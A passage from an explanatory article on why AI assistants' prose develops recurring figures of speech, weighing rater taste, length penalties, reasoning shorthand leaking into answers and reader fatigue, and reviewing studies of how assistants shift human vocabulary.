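Many figures of speech add words. In the first section, the literal explanation of the slow laptop has 33 words and the desk version has 36. With β at 0.04, a penalty of 0.01 per token would roughly double the odds of a figure that saved three tokens and halve the odds of one that added three. Pressure for brevity should therefore encourage short figures like "tabs eat memory" and discourage longer comparisons to desks and filing cabinets, as well as remarks about there always being a form. It doesn't explain the goblins well, since a playful aside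 nearly always makes a response longer.

### Rival explanations

Raters' taste could explain long figures of speech as well as short ones. Tommie Juzek, whose experiment with Ward found a slight preference for overused words, told The Economist that models learn from human feedback what people find impressive. If taste is the cause, figures of speech should become more common during preference training, and raters should choose a figurative version over a literal one with the same content. Nobody has published either measurement for a leading assistant. Taste could also explain why Astra and Opus 5 differ so much, if their developers used different raters or instructions. An explanation based on density would require the two companies to have penalized length to different degrees, which is possible but equally unverified.

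Another possibility is that models carry shorthand from their reasoning into their answers. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often reward the result without requiring the reasoning to be readable. A model may develop shorthand that helps it reason, and some could carry over because the same network writes the answer. In one coding session, Opus 5 wrote four times that tests were "verified red", apparently meaning that it had confirmed they failed on the old code. A programmer can work this out, but the phrase looks more like a note to oneself than an explanation.

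The leak and the pressure for density are easy to confuse, because a length penalty could create the shorthand that then leaks. They differ in where the shorthand should appear first. If it leaks from reasoning into answers, it should become common in the reasoning first, and developers could reduce it by training answers separately. Olmo's reasoning version resembled the leading models, which fits both explanations. So does the finding that differences from the paraphrases were larger in chats and coding sessions than in essays. Clark and colleagues analyzed only final replies, so they could not compare a model's answers with its reasoning.

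It is also possible that the prose is acceptable and readers are tired of it. In *LLM Voice* (2026), the software writer Martin Fowler describes losing the desire to read on, sometimes "to the point of revulsion," when a text seems to come from a language model. He can't always identify the cause, and he is wary of the reaction because people have always complained about changes in language as they get older. The reaction also depends on having read similar texts, so someone who had never read an assistant's prose could find nothing wrong with the same paragraph.

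*AI writing has become harder to read*, a post on the Physics arXiv Blog (2026), suggests that people could also get used to the dense style. That would help where the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity, but not where it comes from the limits of memory. A regular reader might thus come to understand "verified red" more quickly while disliking it more.

### Why one rating cannot register repetition

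Research on repeated exposure suggests that readers can come to enjoy a conspicuous device less each time they see it. Preference data that records only first reactions would miss this. Suppose a reader at first values the desk metaphor 0.20 more than a literal explanation, as in the laptop example, and that each further encounter lowers this value by 0.02. By the eleventh encounter, the reader values the two equally, and after that prefers the literal explanation. Over fifty encounters, the metaphor's average value is 0.29 below that of the literal explanation. Someone who sees the metaphor five times a day would reach the eleventh encounter on the third day.

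A rater who sees the metaphor once records only the 0.20, and the reward model applies it to every answer, including the fiftieth.

Paid raters read many answers, so they may tire of the desk metaphor before customers do. But they can vote against it only when one answer in a pair uses it and the other doesn't. If the assistant uses the metaphor in half its explanations of memory, and the answers in each pair are independent, half the pairs offer that choice. If it uses the metaphor in 95% of them, fewer than one pair in ten does, because both answers usually contain it. As a habit spreads beyond half the answers, the preference data contains less and less evidence against it.

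For the same reason, rewarding novelty can produce sameness. Imagine a model that knows 100 fresh images for explaining memory. It uses each in 0.05% of its answers and explains memory literally in the other 95%. Raters like 99 of the images enough to give them a reward gap of 0.20 over a literal explanation. They like the remaining image, the houseguest who never quite leaves the kitchen, slightly more, with a gap of 0.40, which means they would choose it over a literal explanation about 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, repeated rounds of training would have these results:

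| Rounds of training | Literal | Houseguest | The other 99 images together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 1 | 71% | 2% | 27% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| 3 | 1% | 80% | 20% |

Every rater rewarded the houseguest image, which was new to them, and a check against human writing would also show that it is rare. Yet the model ends up using it in four out of five answers. Novelty depends on what a reader has already seen, and a reward for a single answer doesn't take that into account.

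A model can also repeat the phrasing around its images. It might write "less like a filing cabinet and more like a desk" in one answer and "less like a ladder and more like a river" in the next, using four different images but the same "less like X and more like Y" frame. A rater who sees only one of these sentences may find it fresh, while a daily reader will notice the frame. Graphite's count for that frame is consistent with this repetition, but it doesn't show that a reward for novelty caused it.

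Here is how the explanations compare with the evidence so far.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' taste | Figures become more common during preference training, including long analogies and playful asides | A slight preference for overused words, but no count of figures before and after preference training |
| Pressure for density | Short figures and missing small words become more common, while long analogies become rarer | Many personifying verbs and dropped "that"s, and a small model that learned to drop "that", but no comparison of short and long figures |
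| Leaking reasoning language | Shorthand appears in the reasoning first and then in answers | Larger effects in a reasoning model and in long sessions, but no comparison of reasoning with answers |
| Readers' fatigue | New readers like the prose more than regular readers do | Complaints from regular readers, but no study that follows readers over time |

Reader fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because researchers can count differences between the models' prose and people's without asking any reader. Claude's scores also changed between versions, so its writing changed as well as its readers. But these differences aren't necessarily faults, and fatigue may determine which ones people come to resent. The four explanations are also compatible. For example, pressure for brevity might favor a personifying verb, raters might find it lively, and readers might object only after seeing it many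 times.

The improvement in Opus 5.5 doesn't help identify what caused the habit, because a developer can reduce a habit by training directly against it, whatever its cause.

### The loop through people

Raters also read assistants' prose in their own work and in what others publish. If reading it changes the words they use or like, future preference data will partly reflect the style of earlier models.

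The best evidence that assistants affect people's language comes from speech, where speakers can't paste in a model's words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, transcribed podcasts and kept those that sounded unscripted. After later updates, their collection reached 737,083 hours from 824,634 episodes. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of other words whose use had followed a similar trend before the release.

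In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). It rose by about 30% in business and education podcasts, though the education result was not quite statistically significant, and it fell slightly in sports. Of the 36 words that GPT models most strongly preferred when editing human text, 28 increased in use, 13 of them clearly, and two clearly declined.

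After mid-2024, use of "delve" fell back to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once they knew it as a sign of AI. Newer GPT models also used it less, so people may simply have come across it less often. "Boast," "meticulous" and "showcase," which attracted less attention, remained more common than expected.

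The same researchers had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup." After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud for an imagined human partner. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23%. When they had to choose the better label for a picture, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

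That last choice resembles a rater's task, and 63% is a stronger preference than the 55% in the laptop example. But participants had only one word to judge, which they had encountered a few minutes earlier. Two full answers differ in many ways, so a rater would rarely choose between them based on a single word. The experiment also used ordinary synonyms and lasted one session, so it doesn't show that people come to prefer an assistant's metaphors or that any preference would last until the following week.

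Evidence from writing is harder to interpret. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an August press release, summarizes a study by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues of more than 880,000 texts. When three language models rewrote human texts, variation in the writing's complexity fell by 21 to 50%, although the meaning stayed nearly the same. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), the study's preprint, includes range of vocabulary and the distance between connected words among its measures of complexity, but not figurative language.

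Sourati and colleagues also followed Reddit stories, local news and scientific abstracts over several years. In all three, variation in complexity declined after ChatGPT's release, though in the abstracts it had already been declining. Because the samples include texts written with or by AI, the decline may reflect how many people used the tools, and it doesn't show that anyone writes differently without them. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the study, goes further in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), saying that even people who don't use AI start to imitate its style because it sounds powerful. The podcasts offer some support for this in the use of single words.

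People don't always like what assistants do to their prose. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote essays with or without a language model, and those who relied on it heavily were more likely to say the result was less creative and not in their own voice. Druck told Franzen that people say they are changing their habits to avoid sounding like AI, and recalled a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had typed the dash on a slide. Graphite hasn't studied this systematically.

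Future raters' taste could therefore shift in either direction. Raters who absorb an assistant's phrasing without noticing may find it natural and reward it more, as the picture game suggests. Raters who recognize a phrase as a machine's may rate it lower, as the decline of "delve" suggests, and as Juzek and Ward suspected when their raters disliked "nuanced." If both happen, training would remove the well-known habits while the others grew until people noticed them too. Graphite found a similar turnover between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, which shared only 45% of the tells found across the two models. But developers could produce the same pattern by removing well-known habits one at a time, without any change in raters.

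AI judges could also be part of the feedback loop. Graphite estimates that AI now writes half of new online articles, so a language model trained on recent text will assign higher probability to the imagery that earlier assistants used most. If reward models score predictable text higher, they may also score this imagery higher.

There is good evidence that assistants influence people's spoken vocabulary and, in the short term, their word choice. It is still conjecture that they lastingly change raters' taste for figurative language, in either direction, or that such a change affects later models. Nobody appears to have compared the choices of raters who use assistants daily with those of raters who seldom do, or to have asked new raters to judge pairs of answers that others judged before ChatGPT.
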